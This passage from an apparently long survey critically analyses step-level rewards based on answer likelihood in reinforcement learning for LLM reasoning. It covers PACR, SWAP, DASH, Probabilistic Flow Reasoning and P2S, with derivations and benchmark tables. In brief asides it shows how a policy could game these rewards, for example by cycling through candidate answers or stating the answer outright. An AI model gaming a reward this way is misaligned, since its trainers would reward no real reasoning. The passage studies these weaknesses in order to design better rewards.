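| Step 4 | 0.81 (1) | 0, no such step | −2.30 (0) |

One chain in three is correct, so every token in the correct chain has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.70. In the third chain, the first three steps have an advantage of −0.265 and the last has −0.30. The step scores only slightly change the advantages that the outcome reward alone would give. They also don't single out the third chain's best step, which was noticing the double counting. That step raised the likelihood more than sevenfold, but it gets the same 0.35 as the two steps before it because the return includes the mistake that follows.

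### Gains in sound and unsound chains

Before training, Yoon and colleagues tested their premise about gains. They had several open models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, write one chain for each question in a large set. Chains that ended in the correct answer had a larger share of positive gains than chains that didn't.

Part of this difference follows from how it is measured. A correct chain usually states or nearly states the reference answer towards the end, which raises that answer's probability, while a chain that reaches a different answer lowers it. The difference could therefore come from the last few steps, even if the earlier gains contain no useful information.

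A second comparison avoids this problem by looking only at chains with the correct final answer. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5 score the logic of each chain from 0 to 5, then used the scores to separate coherent chains from spurious ones, which reach the right answer through flawed or irrelevant steps. Coherent chains had a larger share of positive gains. This is better evidence that gains reflect the quality of the reasoning, although it relies on one model's judgment and compares only group averages. The two groups could still overlap heavily, which would make gains less reliable for scoring individual chains, as a trainer has to do.

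Yoon and colleagues also tested whether larger gains mark more important steps. They drew pairs of steps from correct chains and asked GPT-5 which step in each pair was more critical. It chose the one with the larger gain more often than chance. But the instructions asked which step did more to raise the likelihood of reaching the chain's predicted answer. In a correct chain, that is close to the definition of the step gain, so the result shows that GPT-5's judgments of this quantity tend to match the policy's probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the gain measures importance in a wider sense.

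The paper's examples are mixed on that point. Large gains sometimes mark an insight and sometimes the calculation that makes an immediate answer possible. In one example, the step that introduces Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, has a gain of 4.83, far more than the routine algebra around it. In a currency problem, the model plans two conversions and a subtraction in its fourth step, but the largest gain, 5.81, comes in the seventh, when it carries out the first division. In a problem about the median of a run of consecutive integers, the model sets up the equation 27a + 351 = 2187, and the paper identifies the arithmetic that solves it as the pivotal moment.

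### When the model can see the answer

Yoon and colleagues also prove that the expected step gain is never negative if the model draws its next step while it can see the reference answer. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × ln( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) )

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The proof starts from Bayes' rule:

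p(answer given prefix and step) = p(step given prefix and answer) × p(answer given prefix) / p(step given prefix)

Dividing both sides by p(answer given prefix) and taking logarithms turns the left side into the step gain:

step gain = ln( p(step given prefix and answer) / p(step given prefix) )

A step thus has a positive gain exactly when knowing the answer would make the model more likely to write that step. If P is the distribution of next steps for a model that sees the answer, and Q is the distribution for the same model without it, then the average gain over steps drawn from P is KL(P ‖ Q), which cannot be negative.

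During training, however, the policy isn't given the answer, so it draws its steps from Q. The average of the same logarithm over Q is −KL(Q ‖ P), which cannot be positive. An invented example shows how far apart the two averages can be. Suppose the policy has added 33 and 20, and its next step either points out the double counting or settles on 53. Before this step, 47 has a probability of 0.10.

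| Next step | Probability without the answer | Probability of 47 after the step | Probability with the answer | Step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the double counting | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | +1.50 |
| Settles on 53 | 0.8 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | −2.08 |

A model that sees the answer has an average gain of 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = +1.15. The policy being trained has an average gain of 0.2 × 1.50 − 0.8 × 2.08 = −1.36. The average probability of 47 is 0.10 both before and after the policy's step, but the fall in probability lowers the logarithm more than the rise increases it.

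Both results assume that the likelihood before a step equals the average likelihood after it, as it would if all the probabilities came from one consistent model. The likelihoods that PACR measures needn't satisfy this, because they come from forcing the policy to answer at once, and a policy often answers better after writing out some working. The average gain can therefore be positive during training, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

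The theorem also doesn't show that a step with a positive gain is sound. Yoon and colleagues assume that a capable model that sees the correct answer will write faithful reasoning towards it. But the model could instead write "The answer is 47" as its next step, which would have a large gain and contain no reasoning.

### What paying by the step changes

Without discounting or rescaling, Dense-PACR pushes the policy in the same average direction as a single reward at the end of the chain, even though it appears to identify which steps helped. An earlier section noted this property for PRIME, and the derivation for step gains is short.

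Let Lₖ be the logarithm of the answer likelihood after step k, and let T be the last step. With γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel:

return from step k = (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁) + (Lₖ₊₁ − Lₖ) + … + (L_T − L_T₋₁) = L_T − Lₖ₋₁

A policy gradient method multiplies this return by the gradient of step k's log-probability. The subtracted value, Lₖ₋₁, depends only on the text before step k, so it is a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. The remaining term, the final log-likelihood L_T, is the same for every step in the chain. So if the trainer treats the gains as fixed numbers, the expected gradient is the same as for the chain-level log-probability reward, without the supervised term discussed in the previous section.

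The first two chains above share their opening two steps. From step 3, the first has a return of 3.11 and the second has −2.08, a difference of 5.19. Their final log-likelihoods, −0.11 and −5.30, also differ by 5.19. Training depends on how the policy's options at a given point compare, and subtracting the same number from every option's score doesn't change the comparison.

Rewarding each step can still change how noisy the gradient is. A baseline reduces noise if it predicts the final reward well from the prefix, but the likelihood of an immediate answer may not predict it well. In the earlier fraction problem, writing the equation makes success nearly certain, yet the likelihood of answering immediately stays at 0.04. Subtracting its logarithm, −3.22, gives nearly every continuation a return of about 3.2, whereas a good baseline would bring these returns close to zero. Comparing chains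 in a group removes some of this excess. Only experiments can show whether the step-by-step measurements reduce the noise or add to it, and Yoon and colleagues do not measure this.

### How discounting and rescaling change the goal

With γ below 1, the intermediate likelihoods no longer cancel. Collecting the terms gives

return from step k = (1 − γ) × [ Lₖ + γLₖ₊₁ + … + γ^(T−k−1) × L_T₋₁ ] + γ^(T−k) × L_T − Lₖ₋₁

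The last term is still a baseline. The rest is a weighted average of the log-likelihoods after step k and every later step. Discounting therefore rewards the policy for making the answer likely early and keeping it likely, as well as for how likely the answer is at the end of the chain.

Suppose two four-step chains both raise the answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.90. The first goes through 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the second through 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Without discounting, both have a return of 3.81 from the first step. With γ = 0.9, the first chain's return is 3.73 and the second's is 2.95, even though the second's first three steps may have been a careful set-up that made the solution possible. If PACR used this γ, a gain 20 sentences later would count for only 12% of its value.

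An early rise in the answer's probability isn't necessarily desirable. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses changes in a model's confidence as a signal of reasoning quality, but it treats confidence that comes too early as a fault to correct.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, deliberately change the goal with a discount to shorten chains. At each boundary between segments of a chain, they force the policy to answer several times within 16 tokens and record the share of correct answers, a sampling-based measure related to answer likelihood. The shaping part of a segment's reward is the share after it, multiplied by γ, minus the share before it. γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. With γ = 0.9, a long segment that raises the share from 0.80 to 0.85 earns 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.80 = −0.035,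 whereas one that raises it from 0 to 0.05 earns +0.045. The discount therefore reduces the reward for long segments most when the policy could already answer. On three models, average accuracy was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO, and responses were 23% to 32% shorter.

The same formula would have the opposite effect in PACR. Discounting a share of correct answers lowers the reward, because the share is never negative. PACR uses the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so discounting it would raise the reward, most of all where the answer is least likely.

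Rescaling changes PACR's goal further. Dividing by the range of returns weights each step number according to how much the group's chains differ there. If the highest and lowest returns at step 3 are 0.02 apart, rescaling stretches that difference to the full distance from 0 to 1, just as it would a difference of 5. The score at a given step number also compares chains with different prefixes. Suppose two chains both end with the answer's probability at 0.90, but before the last step it was 0.40 in one and 0.01 in the other. Their returns from that step are 0.81 and 4.50, so in a group of these two, the steady chain scores 0 and the one that had gone astray scores 1. Under the plain sum, the different starting points would act as baselines and average out. They no longer do so exactly when the trainer divides by a range that depends on the sampled chains.

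Treating missing steps as 0 makes the scores depend on chain length. If every chain still running at step 12 has a negative return from there, a chain that ended at step 11 sets the top of the scale with its 0, and the chains still running all score below 1. The actual Dense-PACR is therefore not equivalent to one final reward, but the differences come from the discount and the rescaling, neither of which was designed to identify the steps that caused success.

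### Shaping rewards and the end of the chain

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used extra rewards for progress, which they call shaping rewards. These rewards can go wrong in simple ways. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

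Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ, and rewards each move by the change:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a full circle returns to the same potential and earns no net extra reward. Ng and colleagues prove that this extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. For a language model, the state is the prefix. The step gain has this form if Φ is the logarithm of the answer likelihood and γ is 1. The sparse score does not have this form because it counts rises without subtracting falls.

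The guarantee has a condition that matters for tasks with an end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt of N moves:

total with shaping = original total + γᴺ × Φ(end state) − Φ(start state)

Subtracting the start state's potential doesn't affect which policy is best, because the start is the same for every policy. But the end state depends on the policy's choices, so its potential can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between one end state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the choices are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero at every end state restores the guarantee that shaping won't change the best policy.

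PACR does not meet this condition, because L_T differs from chain to chain. If L_T were fixed at 0, the last step in the chain that reaches 47 would get 0 − (−0.92) = +0.92 instead of +0.81. In the chain that stops at 53, the final wrong conclusion would get 0 − (−3.22) = +3.22. Every chain for this question, including these two, would then have the same total of 3.91.

The return from any step k would be −Lₖ₋₁, which is purely a baseline. Shaping with the guarantee therefore doesn't change the average direction of training in a policy gradient method that uses complete chains, and can affect only the noise. Other reinforcement learning methods, which build up estimates of each state's value one move at a time, can learn faster from such rewards. Klassen notes that the potential should ideally approximate the best total reward attainable from each state, which for reasoning would mean the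 chance of eventual success rather than the chance of answering correctly at once.

On average, the undiscounted sum adds guidance only through the final likelihood, a term that the guarantee requires to be zero. This need not be harmful, because a policy that always gives the reference answer with certainty would maximise both the outcome reward and the likelihood. The chain-level experiments illustrated why these two goals can conflict when the policy can't reach that ideal. The logarithm favours leaving some probability on every plausible answer, and the likelihood counts only one way of writing the answer. In PACR, the weight of 0.1 and the rescaling limit the effect of any conflict.

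Zhang and colleagues explicitly invoke the guarantee for CRM, the process reward model whose step rewards sum to the log of the predicted probability that the chain is correct. That probability also varies between finished chains, so the same objection applies.

### Results on three models

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, the last with its built-in thinking mode switched off. The training problems came from MATH, and the two larger models trained only on the harder levels. The policy generated eight chains per problem. The baseline was Dr. GRPO with the outcome reward alone. The researchers tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks using greedy decoding. They chose the weights 0.9 and 0.1 after searching over several values of each, whereas the baseline has no such weights to tune.

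The last column of the table leaves out AIME 2024 and averages the other four benchmarks.

| Model | Version of PACR | Average with Dr. GRPO | Average with PACR | Gain | Gain without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Sparse | 41.7 | 42.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| | Dense | 41.7 | 44.2 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sparse | 49.6 | 51.0 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| | Dense | 49.6 | 52.6 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
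| Qwen3-4B | Sparse | 54.6 | 55.3 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| | Dense | 54.6 | 57.6 | +3.0 | +2.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Dense-PACR solved 13 of them and Dr. GRPO solved 9. This four-problem difference accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.0 points gained in the average.

Differences of this size are common on AIME. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample the responses. It found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with AIME 2024 among the worst affected benchmarks, and recommends averaging at least ten runs. Greedy decoding removes this source of noise from PACR's tests, but training runs with different seeds still produce different models. Yoon and colleagues report averages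 over three runs, but all nine of their AIME scores for trained models correspond to whole numbers of problems, which would be an unlikely coincidence for averages of three.

The size of Dense-PACR's gain depends on which scores are used for the Dr. GRPO baseline. Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and averaged 51.4% over the five benchmarks. Yoon and colleagues' rerun of the method scored 30.0% and 49.6%. Compared with the original scores, Dense-PACR only matches the baseline on AIME, at 43.3%, and its lead on the five-benchmark average is 1.2 points instead of 3.0. On the other four benchmarks, the rerun scored about a point higher on average than the original.

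If every problem counts equally, Dense-PACR's gains are about 0.4 points on the smallest model, 0.8 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 on Qwen3-4B. These figures weight the five test sets by the sizes listed in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025): 30 problems for AIME 2024, 83 for AMC (more than the 40 used to test PURE), 500 for MATH, 272 for Minerva and 675 for OlympiadBench.

The result for Qwen3-4B is the strongest. Most of the gain comes from OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 46.8% with Dr. GRPO to 55.0% with Dense-PACR. That is about 55 more problems solved, too many to explain by a few lucky answers. Accuracy on MATH fell by 1.6 points. Sparse-PACR did nearly as well on OlympiadBench, at 54.4%, and its average over the four benchmarks other than AIME was slightly higher than Dense-PACR's because it scored better on AMC. Sparse-PACR gives each chain a single reward, so the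 gain on this model doesn't seem to depend on giving different steps different credit.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the finer reward is consistently better because Dense-PACR had the higher average on all three models. But the two versions differ in more than how finely they distribute credit, since one counts positive gains and the other measures their size. Based on the derivation above, a more direct test would be to add the final log-likelihood once per chain at the same small weight, which the paper does not try. If that worked as well, the intermediate measurements would be unnecessary.

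With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both versions of PACR improved faster than Dr. GRPO at first and finished higher. The training curves are plotted against training steps, so they don't show the time needed to score the reference answer after every sentence of every chain.

### Penalising the weaker steps

Dense-PACR's step scores are never negative. Yoon and colleagues compared this design with the leave-one-out baseline that PRIME also uses, which subtracts the average return of the other chains at the same step number, so a step with a below-average return gets a negative score. Training with this baseline improved faster at first but levelled off early, and the version without negative scores ended with higher accuracy. The researchers explain this by arguing that penalising weak steps makes the policy abandon some lines of reasoning too soon, while rewarding only the better steps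 lets it keep exploring.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. Leave-one-out scores keep the scale of the original gains, whereas the rescaled scores can't exceed 1. For step 1 of the three chains above, the leave-one-out scores range from −3.50 to +4.30, a spread nearly eight times as wide as that of the rescaled scores. At a weight of 0.1, the correct chain would get +0.10 from its step score under rescaling but +0.43 under leave-one-out, which is not far below the +0.60 from its outcome reward. A much stronger step reward could by itself explain both the faster start and the early plateau.

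The sign of the scores should also matter less than it appears to. Subtracting 0.5 from every rescaled score would make many of them negative but wouldn't change the expected gradient, because a constant is a baseline too. With only eight chains per problem, the sign could still affect training, because rewarding every sampled step makes whatever the policy wrote more probable. A run with the rescaled scores shifted down by 0.5 would show whether the penalties or the larger scale caused the plateau.

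## Rewarding only new highs in the answer's probability: SWAP

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from the University of California, San Diego and Amazon, uses step gains mainly to shorten chains, whereas PACR uses them to raise accuracy. Reasoning models often keep writing long after the extra text has stopped helping. The usual remedy lowers the reward for a long chain as a whole, which discourages useful steps as much as useless ones. The paper's method, SWAP (Step-wise Adaptive Penalization), puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least to the answer's likelihood.

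### Payments and penalties

SWAP splits a chain into steps of about 350 tokens, up to a maximum of 25 steps, so chains longer than about 8,750 tokens get longer steps. The trainer therefore scores the reference answer at most 26 times per chain, including once before any reasoning, whereas PACR scores it after every sentence.

Let ℓₖ be the log-probability of the reference answer after step k, averaged over the answer's tokens. A step earns a reward only if it lifts this value above every earlier one:

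new-high reward of step k = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

The penalty depends on the lengths of the correct chains in the group. Their median is the target, and a longer chain gets

total penalty = λ × (length − target) / target

With λ = 1, the value in the experiments, a chain 40% over the target has a penalty of 0.4. Chains within the target have none. SWAP divides the penalty among the steps in proportion to a weight:

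weight of step k = exp(−step gain of step k / τ)

The paper gives no value for τ. With τ = 1, each step's weight is the answer's likelihood before the step divided by its likelihood after, so a step that halves the likelihood gets four times as large a share of the penalty as one that doubles it.

The table applies these rules to the four-step chain that counts the multiples of 3 or 5. The whole chain would fit into one 350-token step, so each line stands for a longer block of text. The figures use the total log-probability instead of the average.

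| Step | Answer likelihood after it | Step gain | New-high reward | Share of the penalty (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 33 multiples of 3 | 0.05 | +0.92 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 2: 20 multiples of 5, total 53 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0 | 57% |
| 3: 6 numbers counted twice | 0.40 | +2.30 | 2.08 | 5% |
| 4: 53 − 6 = 47 | 0.90 | +0.81 | 0.81 | 20% |

Step 3 earns 2.08 instead of 2.30 because the first 0.22 of its gain only makes up for the fall in step 2. Step 2 receives more than half of the penalty, although its count is correct and the solution depends on it.

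The comparison with all earlier values matters because SWAP's new-high reward does not penalize a fall in likelihood. If the trainer only replaced negative gains with zero, a policy could repeatedly lower the likelihood from 0.90 to 0.01 and raise it back, earning 4.50 each time, like the simulated cyclist who rode in circles. Under SWAP, returning to 0.90 earns no reward because it doesn't exceed the running maximum.

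A step's reward is its new-high reward minus its share of the penalty. The trainer normalises these rewards using the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group's correct chains. A token's process advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps.

Subtracting the mean acts as a second length penalty, even if λ is zero. Suppose a group has two correct chains, one with 4 steps and one with 20, and each has new-high rewards totalling 3.81. The mean is 7.62/24 = 0.3175 per step. Before division by the standard deviation, the process advantage of the first token is 3.81 − 4 × 0.3175 = +2.54 in the short chain and 3.81 − 20 × 0.3175 = −2.54 in the long one.

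### Chains that abandon the right answer

Suppose the policy adds a fifth step that rejects 47, and the answer's likelihood drops to 0.01. The ordinary gain for that step is −4.50, which brings the total of the five gains to −0.69, correctly reflecting that the answer is now less likely than at the start. The new-high rewards still total 3.81, because they always add up to the highest log-likelihood in the chain minus the first, whatever happens after the peak. A policy could exploit this by going through many candidate answers, one of which happens to be right, before settling on a wrong one.

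SWAP prevents this by counting step rewards only in chains with a correct final answer:

advantage of a token = outcome advantage + 0.3 × process advantage, if the final answer is correct

advantage of a token = outcome advantage, otherwise

So the five-step chain gets no credit for reaching 47. Its first four steps get the same negative advantage as the fifth, as they would in plain GRPO.

Such chains do occur. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call the change from a right answer to a wrong one "answer drift". Their method, DASH, is meant to keep the credit that SWAP's rule discards. It finds the places where a chain commits to an answer and compares each answer with the reference. If 47 is the first answer stated in the five-step chain, the reasoning up to it gets a small positive advantage and the fifth step gets a negative one. DASH needs no likelihoods, but it can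 only score text around a stated answer.

With a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48%, and adding it to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%. The evidence that DASH works by correcting drift is mixed. Lee and colleagues found the most drift on AIME 2025, where DASH raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered Dr. GRPO's by 2.8 points.

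### Most steps have almost no gain

In the SWAP paper, most individual steps had gains close to zero. Only 4% exceeded 0.5, and longer chains had a smaller share of high-gain steps. The paper takes this as a sign that redundant text builds up as chains grow.

The pattern is partly arithmetic, because the total rise in a chain is limited. A chain that starts at a log-likelihood of −3.91 can have at most seven new highs that each add more than 0.5, whether it has 10 steps or 25. It is also unclear whether the 4% figure is based on probabilities or log-probabilities, since the paper describes a change in probability but calculates the reward from logarithms. If it is based on probabilities, a steadily rising chain can have only one step that adds more than 0.5, which is exactly 4% of a 25-step chain.

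After training with SWAP, the gains in a sample of 50,000 steps shifted towards positive values. This is consistent with training having removed unhelpful steps, but the average gain would also increase if the same total rise were spread over fewer steps.

### Results at two model sizes

The researchers trained two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. During training, each model generated 16 chains per problem, each with at most 12,000 tokens. The researchers tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks and averaged over 16 samples per question, which makes scores on the small AIME sets less noisy than using a single greedy answer would. Laser-D and L1-Exact, in the table below, are earlier methods that control the length of the whole chain.

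| Model | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| | Laser-D | 50.8 | 5,726 |
| | SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |
| 7B | Before training | 64.2 | 8,283 |
| | L1-Exact | 59.0 | 3,256 |
| | Laser-D | 66.7 | 4,573 |
| | SWAP | 66.8 | 4,072 |

SWAP shortened the smaller model's responses by 64.3% and raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The biggest improvement was on OlympiadBench, from 35.1% to 45.1%, while accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 23.5% to 23.3%. SWAP shortened the larger model's responses by 50.8% and raised its accuracy by 2.6 points. At that size, SWAP is about as accurate as Laser-D and uses 11% fewer tokens, so the case for penalising individual steps is much stronger at 1.5 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

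Step length affected the results. With 150-token steps, accuracy on MATH fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. With 650-token steps, responses on AIME 2024 grew from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens and accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.0%. The researchers chose 350 tokens because it gave the best trade-off on the benchmarks they tested. They also used those benchmarks for the main comparison, so the reported scores may be slightly too favourable.

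### Which parts of the reward help

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also reports what happened to the 1.5-billion-parameter model when the researchers removed or changed parts of the reward.

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Step rewards alone | 45.4 | 4,004 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty on the whole chain | 48.6 | 4,251 |
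| Outcome and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Outcome and step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 53.4 | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Step rewards alone were the only option that left the model worse than before training. Because of how SWAP processes the rewards, this is a weak test of answer likelihood as a reward on its own. If the run kept the rule about correct answers, every failed chain had an advantage of zero. Normalisation also makes the process advantages at the first token average zero over the correct chains. In that case, training did not, on average, favour correct chains over failed ones at the first token.

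Adding step rewards to the outcome reward appears to help. The fairest comparison is between the two runs whose penalty doesn't depend on step gains. The run without step rewards scored 48.6%, and the run with them scored 53.4% at a similar length. But the runs also apply the penalty differently, since one subtracts it from the final reward and the other spreads it over the steps of correct chains.

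The table omits the obvious baseline, plain GRPO with neither step rewards nor a length penalty. This baseline appears only in training curves, where its responses settle at around 5,500 tokens with relatively low validation accuracy. The paper gives no benchmark scores for it, so the 52.5% for outcome and step rewards without a penalty can't show how much the step rewards added to ordinary training.

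Directing the penalty at low-gain steps, as SWAP does, made responses 25% shorter than spreading it evenly, with the same average accuracy of 53.4%. A stronger even penalty might also have shortened responses, with some unknown loss of accuracy. The ablation also has no run with the penalty weights shuffled among the steps, which would show whether targeting low-gain steps in particular matters.

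On MATH, raising the weight on the step rewards from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the average response from 3,374 to 1,868 tokens while accuracy stayed above 87.5%. At weights above about 0.4, accuracy on both AIME tests fell sharply, probably because training had begun to remove steps that hard problems need.

### Does a low gain mean a step is unnecessary?

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that SWAP and similar methods may undervalue preparatory steps, because their benefit does not yet show in the answer's probability. The equation in the earlier fraction problem is such a step. SWAP's long steps reduce this undervaluing when a set-up and the calculation that uses it fall within the same 350 tokens, but in a long solution the two may be thousands of tokens apart.

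Their alternative measures how much the model's answer depends on its ability to produce a step. They give the model the prefix before the step and have it answer immediately. They then train a copy of the model to make the step less probable after that prefix, and compare the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the same answer. They treat the step as important if the probability changes a lot in either direction. The answer they use is the model's own, which may be wrong.

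Retraining a copy for every step is too slow during reinforcement learning, so Li and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict which steps are important. Its training labels came from the steps of 1,000 correct chains per model, with the top 40% counted as important. During reinforcement learning, unimportant steps in correct chains get less positive credit, and important steps get no negative credit.

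They trained the same two DeepSeek models as the SWAP researchers and report higher average accuracy than all the methods they compared, including SWAP, with responses up to 62% shorter than before training. This doesn't show that their measure identifies important steps better than SWAP's, because the training rules also differ. They also tested the measure directly by deleting low-scoring steps from finished chains, but compared it only with scores based on attention and entropy. That experiment therefore doesn't test their objection to likelihood gains, though the objection is plausible.

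Step rewards other than SWAP's can also shorten chains. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that adding another kind of step reward to PPO and Reinforce++ makes output much shorter while maintaining accuracy.

### The same maximum as a single reward

*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed the same new-high formula a month before SWAP, calling it marginal information gain. The policy numbers its own steps. On MATH, a 32-billion-parameter model writes up to five equivalent forms of each reference answer, and the trainer scores the most probable one. A chain that leads to "1.6" therefore doesn't lose reward when the dataset's answer is "8/5".

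But they use the rewards quite differently. The trainer adds up a chain's new-high rewards, compares the total with those of the other chains in the group, and gives every reasoning token in the chain the same advantage. Every step in a chain therefore gets equal credit, although Wang and colleagues present this as a solution to credit assignment. Since all chains for a question start from the same likelihood, their totals differ only in the highest log-likelihood each one reaches, and the measurements after each step serve only to find that peak.

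This reward also doesn't check whether the chain's final answer is correct. The five-step chain that moves away from 47 earns the full 3.81, as does the four-step chain that keeps it, so a separate outcome reward is needed to distinguish them. A third part of the training teaches the policy to imitate its own correct, properly formatted responses.

Wang and colleagues checked several ways of combining the likelihoods on 84 grade-school problems, using 32 sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success. The total of the new highs had a rank correlation of 0.671 with that chance. The final log-likelihood minus the first, which equals the sum of the ordinary gains, reached 0.670, and the final log-likelihood alone reached 0.827. They reject using the final log-likelihood alone because a single number can't assign credit to steps, but their own method also reduces each chain to a single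 number.

The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with four chains per question. On the English version of the question set SCQ5K, accuracy was 64.0% before training, 62.0% with GRPO and 73.0% with SWAP. The paper also reports gains of more than 8 points on visual puzzles that require several steps of spatial reasoning. Some of the other comparisons use very few problems. On the easiest MATH level, the paper calls GRPO's drop from 81.4% to 74.4% "catastrophic", while SWAP reached 86.0%. These percentages correspond to 35, 32 and 37 correct answers out of 43.

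The imitation term accounts for some of the gains. On AIME 2025, the full method scored 13.3%, or 4 problems out of 30, and the version without imitation scored zero. On MATH, removing the term made little difference (61.4% against 60.8%). Plain GRPO has no imitation term, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood reward.

Without SWAP's length penalty or its per-step normalisation, the running maximum would not discourage long chains, because another step can raise the peak but never lower it. On one triangle problem, Wang and colleagues' model wrote 19 steps, while the GRPO model wrote 5. Wang and colleagues warn that dividing the reasoning so finely leaves more room for calculation errors.

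### Gains for single tokens

Probabilistic Flow Reasoning applies the idea to individual tokens. In *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each token as a step and call its step gain its "velocity". *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) had already described reasoning as a process that repeatedly raises the likelihood of the correct answer.

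Liu and colleagues first use the velocity to choose tokens without any training. By Bayes' rule, the velocity, like PACR's step gain, equals the log of the factor by which including the answer in the prompt would multiply the token's probability. No reference answer is available at test time, so they tell the model that it has been given the answer but leave the answer out. For each token, they pick the plausible candidate whose probability this prompt raises most. The score therefore can't measure progress towards a particular answer, but choosing tokens this way raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.8% to 56.7% with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

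Much of the benefit seems to come from finishing within the token limit. On AIME 2024 and the science test GPQA-Diamond together, the method led 48.4% to 42.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it trailed 67.9% to 68.8%, although its responses were still about a third shorter.

For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues add up all the velocities in a chain. The intermediate terms cancel, so every token gets an advantage based only on the final log-likelihood. This is the chain-level log-probability reward from the Meta comparison, although the paper calls it dense.

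They also add a term that trains the policy to imitate its better chains. The term's strength depends on how far a chain's final log-likelihood exceeds the group's average, and it is zero for chains below the average. In a chain of T tokens, token k has weight (k − 1)/T, so in a 1,000-token chain the 101st token has weight 0.1 and the 901st has 0.9. The weights arise because the researchers treat the earlier likelihood in each velocity as a fixed number when they calculate the gradient. Otherwise, the intermediate terms would cancel in the gradient too.

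The resulting weights depend on a token's position but not its velocity. In Liu and colleagues' plots, SWAP has higher accuracy and shorter chains on AIME than GRPO or VeriFree. They attribute the shorter chains to a dense reward that penalises steps with little information gain, but their final formulas contain no such penalty, so the chains must be shorter for another reason.

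## Scoring steps against a written reference solution: P2S

The step rewards described so far measure progress towards a reference answer that is often just a number or a phrase. Such a short target leaves much of the reasoning unscored. For instance, writing the key equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 in the earlier fraction problem earns only a small step gain.

A longer target would carry more information. Some datasets have long answers, but in the Meta comparison, rewarding the likelihood of those answers led models to stop reasoning. Many words in a long answer are also easy to predict regardless of the reasoning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Direct Reasoning Optimization (DRO) therefore gives more weight to the answer tokens whose probability varies most between reasoning chains.

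Another option is to compare the reasoning with a worked solution. Once the policy has written the equation, the solution's next line, 5x = 6x − 14, becomes much more probable, so the equation would earn credit. But many datasets contain only final answers, so in *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) the policy writes the worked solutions itself.

### Choosing a reference chain

For each question, P2S gives the policy the question and the reference answer and samples several candidate chains. It discards any in the wrong format and scores each remaining chain by the log-probability of the reference answer given that chain. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the reference chain. P2S repeats this throughout training, so the reference chains change with the policy.

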